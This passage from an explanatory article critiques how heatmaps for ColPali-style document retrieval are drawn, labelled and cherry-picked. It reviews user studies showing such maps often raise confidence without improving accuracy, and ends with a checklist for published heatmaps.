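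Some tools also vary the transparency. The default setting in Kolena's software for testing AI models makes low-value regions fully transparent, which the documentation describes as "highlighting only the important regions". Combined with min-max scaling, this setting could produce an isolated spot on the heatmap for the irrelevant page in the first table. The patch at 0.11 would disappear and the patch at 0.14 would appear in full colour.

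Constant transparency avoids this problem. It also helps to print the map on its own beside the untouched page, so that readers can see the colours and the text separately.

### Which words the figure includes

When Sentence Transformers adds up the similarities of all query tokens, the summed map doesn't show which word matched where. If the query is "revenue 2019" and the year counts as one token, a patch with 0.70 for "revenue" and 0.20 for "2019" sums to 0.90, and so does a patch with 0.45 for each. Both patches get the same colour, even though the first might be a revenue figure from the wrong year.

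Function words such as "what" and "the" also count as much as "revenue" in the sum. The remedy is to draw one map per token, an option in Sentence Transformers, and put all the maps on the same scale.

Showing a separate map for each token requires choosing which tokens to include. The Hugging Face demo hides special tokens and punctuation, although both contribute to the score. It also hides the word "Question", which the system puts before the query. A second demo on Hugging Face hides numbers and single characters as well. ColPali's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so this hides every digit of "2019" and the "3" in "Q3". In a collection of quarterly reports, those digits may distinguish the right page from all the others.

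Qdrant's tutorial draws similarity maps for the first six tokens of "When did Einstein die?" but labels them only by number. According to its code, ColPali puts "Query: " before each question, so some of the six maps are for tokens in that prefix rather than in the question.

Labels can also end up on the wrong maps. The sample code from Faysse and colleagues makes its labels from the user's query alone, but the model also produces embeddings for the added tokens. If some of these come first and the plotting function pairs labels with maps in order, every label will be shifted. Clay's script avoids this by taking the labels from the processed query, which includes the added tokens. Users of the sample code can catch this error by checking that the labels match the maps in number and order.

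A published figure doesn't need a map for every token, but its caption should list the omitted tokens and give their total contribution to the score.

### Showing only the successes

Clay tested the early ColPali code on a photograph of a cat with the query "Where are the eyes and the ears of the cat?" Clay published one map, the one for "ears", and concluded that the model "accurately focuses on the ears of the cat, showing excellent performance".

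Later in the same article, Clay reports that the software set the model's final matrix to random values each time it loaded the model, so the retrieval scores changed from run to run. The script that drew the map doesn't load a saved matrix, so if Clay's diagnosis is right, the convincing picture came from a model whose last step was at least partly random. This is possible because a random final matrix can preserve much of a map's shape, so a good-looking example proves little about the retriever.

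Even a poor method is likely to supply a convincing example if someone chooses it after seeing the maps. If each map independently has a 10% chance of peaking in the right place, someone who draws ten maps has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of finding at least one that does.

*Towards Natural Language-Based Document Image Retrieval* infers from a single successful attention map that its re-ranking stage can match fine details to some extent. The example is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how often the attention maps miss such details.

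Search tools also limit which heatmaps users see. The second Hugging Face demo draws heatmaps only for pages that the search returned. A relevant page ranked 200th never gets one, although its heatmap might show which word the model failed to match. The demo's figures show the query and the selected word but omit the page score, so users can't see how close the results are. In sample results from the demo's code, the pages score 2,354, 2,314 and 2,312, which puts the third within 2% of the first.

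The remedy is to choose the queries before drawing any maps, ideally at random, and to publish the failures along with the successes. For each query, the figure could show the correct page, even if it ranked low, and the highest-ranked wrong page, both on the same colour scale.

### Calling the map "attention"

The code that Clay reproduces stores the similarities in a variable named `attention_map`, but the function computes dot products between token and patch embeddings, not attention weights. The second Hugging Face demo does the same calculation but labels the result a similarity map.

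ColPali encodes the page before it receives the query, so the query can't affect which parts of the page the model attends to. Other descriptions still suggest that the heatmaps show this kind of attention. Faysse and colleagues write of "model focus zones", and Qdrant tells readers that they can see exactly where the model "looks".

A heatmap title such as "the model looked here" suggests that the content of the bright patch caused the match, but the patch's embedding may contain information from elsewhere on the page. "Similarity to 'revenue'" is accurate and takes up no more space.

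Qdrant advises reading concentrated heat as a match with a specific region, and spread-out heat as several matches or no strong match. This advice can also mislead when each map has its own scale, because a token that matches nothing can still produce a single concentrated spot if one patch is slightly more similar than the rest.

### What people do with heatmaps

Nobody appears to have tested how people use patch-to-token heatmaps in search. Most of the evidence on how people use heatmaps comes from image classification, where users judge whether the model's label is right or predict what the model will do.

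*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which compared people's performance with and without a map. Müller found benefits in 26 of those 47, no effect in 33 and harm in 14. These counts overlap because a single study could find, for example, a benefit for some images and none for others. The review excluded image retrieval, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses.

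Heatmaps do help in some tasks. The benefits usually appeared only where the model was wrong if people had to judge or predict its behaviour, and only where it was right if they had to classify the image themselves. Judging whether a page is relevant seems closer to classifying an image, so if the pattern carries over, heatmaps would help users least when the search engine returns the wrong page.

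Müller cites HIVE, by Kim and colleagues (2022), as a case where maps raised people's trust in the model without improving their decisions. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no effect on accuracy, and Müller lists their study among those where people uncritically agreed with wrong predictions. Colin and colleagues (2022) point out that a map can show where a model gets its evidence but not how it uses that evidence. Their results also differed from those of automated faithfulness measures, so a map that does well in a deletion test may still be of little use to people.

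There is less evidence on whether people notice shortcuts, because only three of the 68 studies asked participants whether a model relied on an artefact in the data. Müller cites one of the three, by a different Kim and colleagues (2018), as evidence that people can misread saliency maps and misjudge how much a feature matters.

#### Confidence without accuracy

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear recent example of misplaced confidence. Its 455 online participants each saw 16 images with heatmaps from one of three common methods, and judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 73%. The other reported figures suggest that they accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

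The study shows that people can feel fairly sure of a judgement based on a heatmap even when the heatmap barely helps them. It doesn't show that the maps caused this confidence, because it had no group without heatmaps.

Labarta and colleagues also varied the colours, using a blue-white-red scale, a softer version of it, and Cividis, a scale designed for people with colour vision deficiency. They report no significant difference in accuracy between the three, but the statistical tests they cite compare people with and without visual impairments, not the colour scales. They did not test a rainbow scale. The 78 participants with impaired vision were about as accurate as the others but less confident, and Cividis did not remove the difference in confidence.

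Some studies measure only how confident people feel. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Such ratings can show which map people find more persuasive, but not whether they trust correct predictions more than wrong ones.

#### A document study with better results

Indrehus and colleagues' study is closer to document search because it tested the heatmap and answer box that their question-answering model displays. Seventeen people, mostly students, judged six answers each. They accepted 88% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones.

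For six more questions, the participants saw the explanations but not the model's answer. They found the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong.

These are good results, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. Participants could see the question, the page and the proposed answer, so they may not have needed the highlighting to spot a mistake. Each part included only two wrong predictions.

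The heatmap seems to have helped less than the box. For correct answers, participants rated the box's quality 6.2 out of 7 and the heatmap's relevance 4.4. They were roughly neutral (3.7) on whether the heatmap matched where they would look, and mostly agreed (5.3) that it sometimes looked plausible while highlighting irrelevant regions. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, but the study didn't measure whether they would.

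The difference between this study and the one by Labarta and colleagues may be due to what people can check. Müller cites an earlier review by Fok and Weld (2023), which suggested that explanations help only to the extent that they let users verify a prediction. A reader shown a box around "$4.2 million" can check whether the text answers the question, but a coloured blob on a photograph offers no such check. Like the box, a retrieval heatmap can point readers to a passage worth reading, even if it explains poorly why the page ranked first.

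#### Maps as an alarm for errors

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested, without human participants, whether odd-looking heatmaps can warn that a model is wrong. The maps changed when the classifier moved to a new hospital, but they didn't identify its errors. For one type of network, the relation between a plausible map and a correct prediction reversed from one hospital to another.

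The paper also points out that, for some networks, a common kind of saliency map is "an exact rearrangement of the class score". Such a map can't provide independent evidence that the decision was right. The same applies to ColPali, because its heatmaps show the same similarities that MaxSim uses. If the retriever wrongly gives a patch a high similarity to "revenue", the same error raises the page's score and brightens the map. Only reading the page can confirm that it deserves its high rank, but a user may take the bright patch as confirmation.

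### What a published heatmap should show

- The lowest and highest raw similarity on the map, as numbers on a colour bar.
- One colour scale for every map in the figure, including those of other pages.
- The patch borders, with a single colour inside each patch.
- A mark on the patch that supplied the token's maximum, or a note that the maximum came from an embedding with no place on the page.
- The map for an unrelated control query on the same page.
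- The page's score, along with the score of the next-ranked page.
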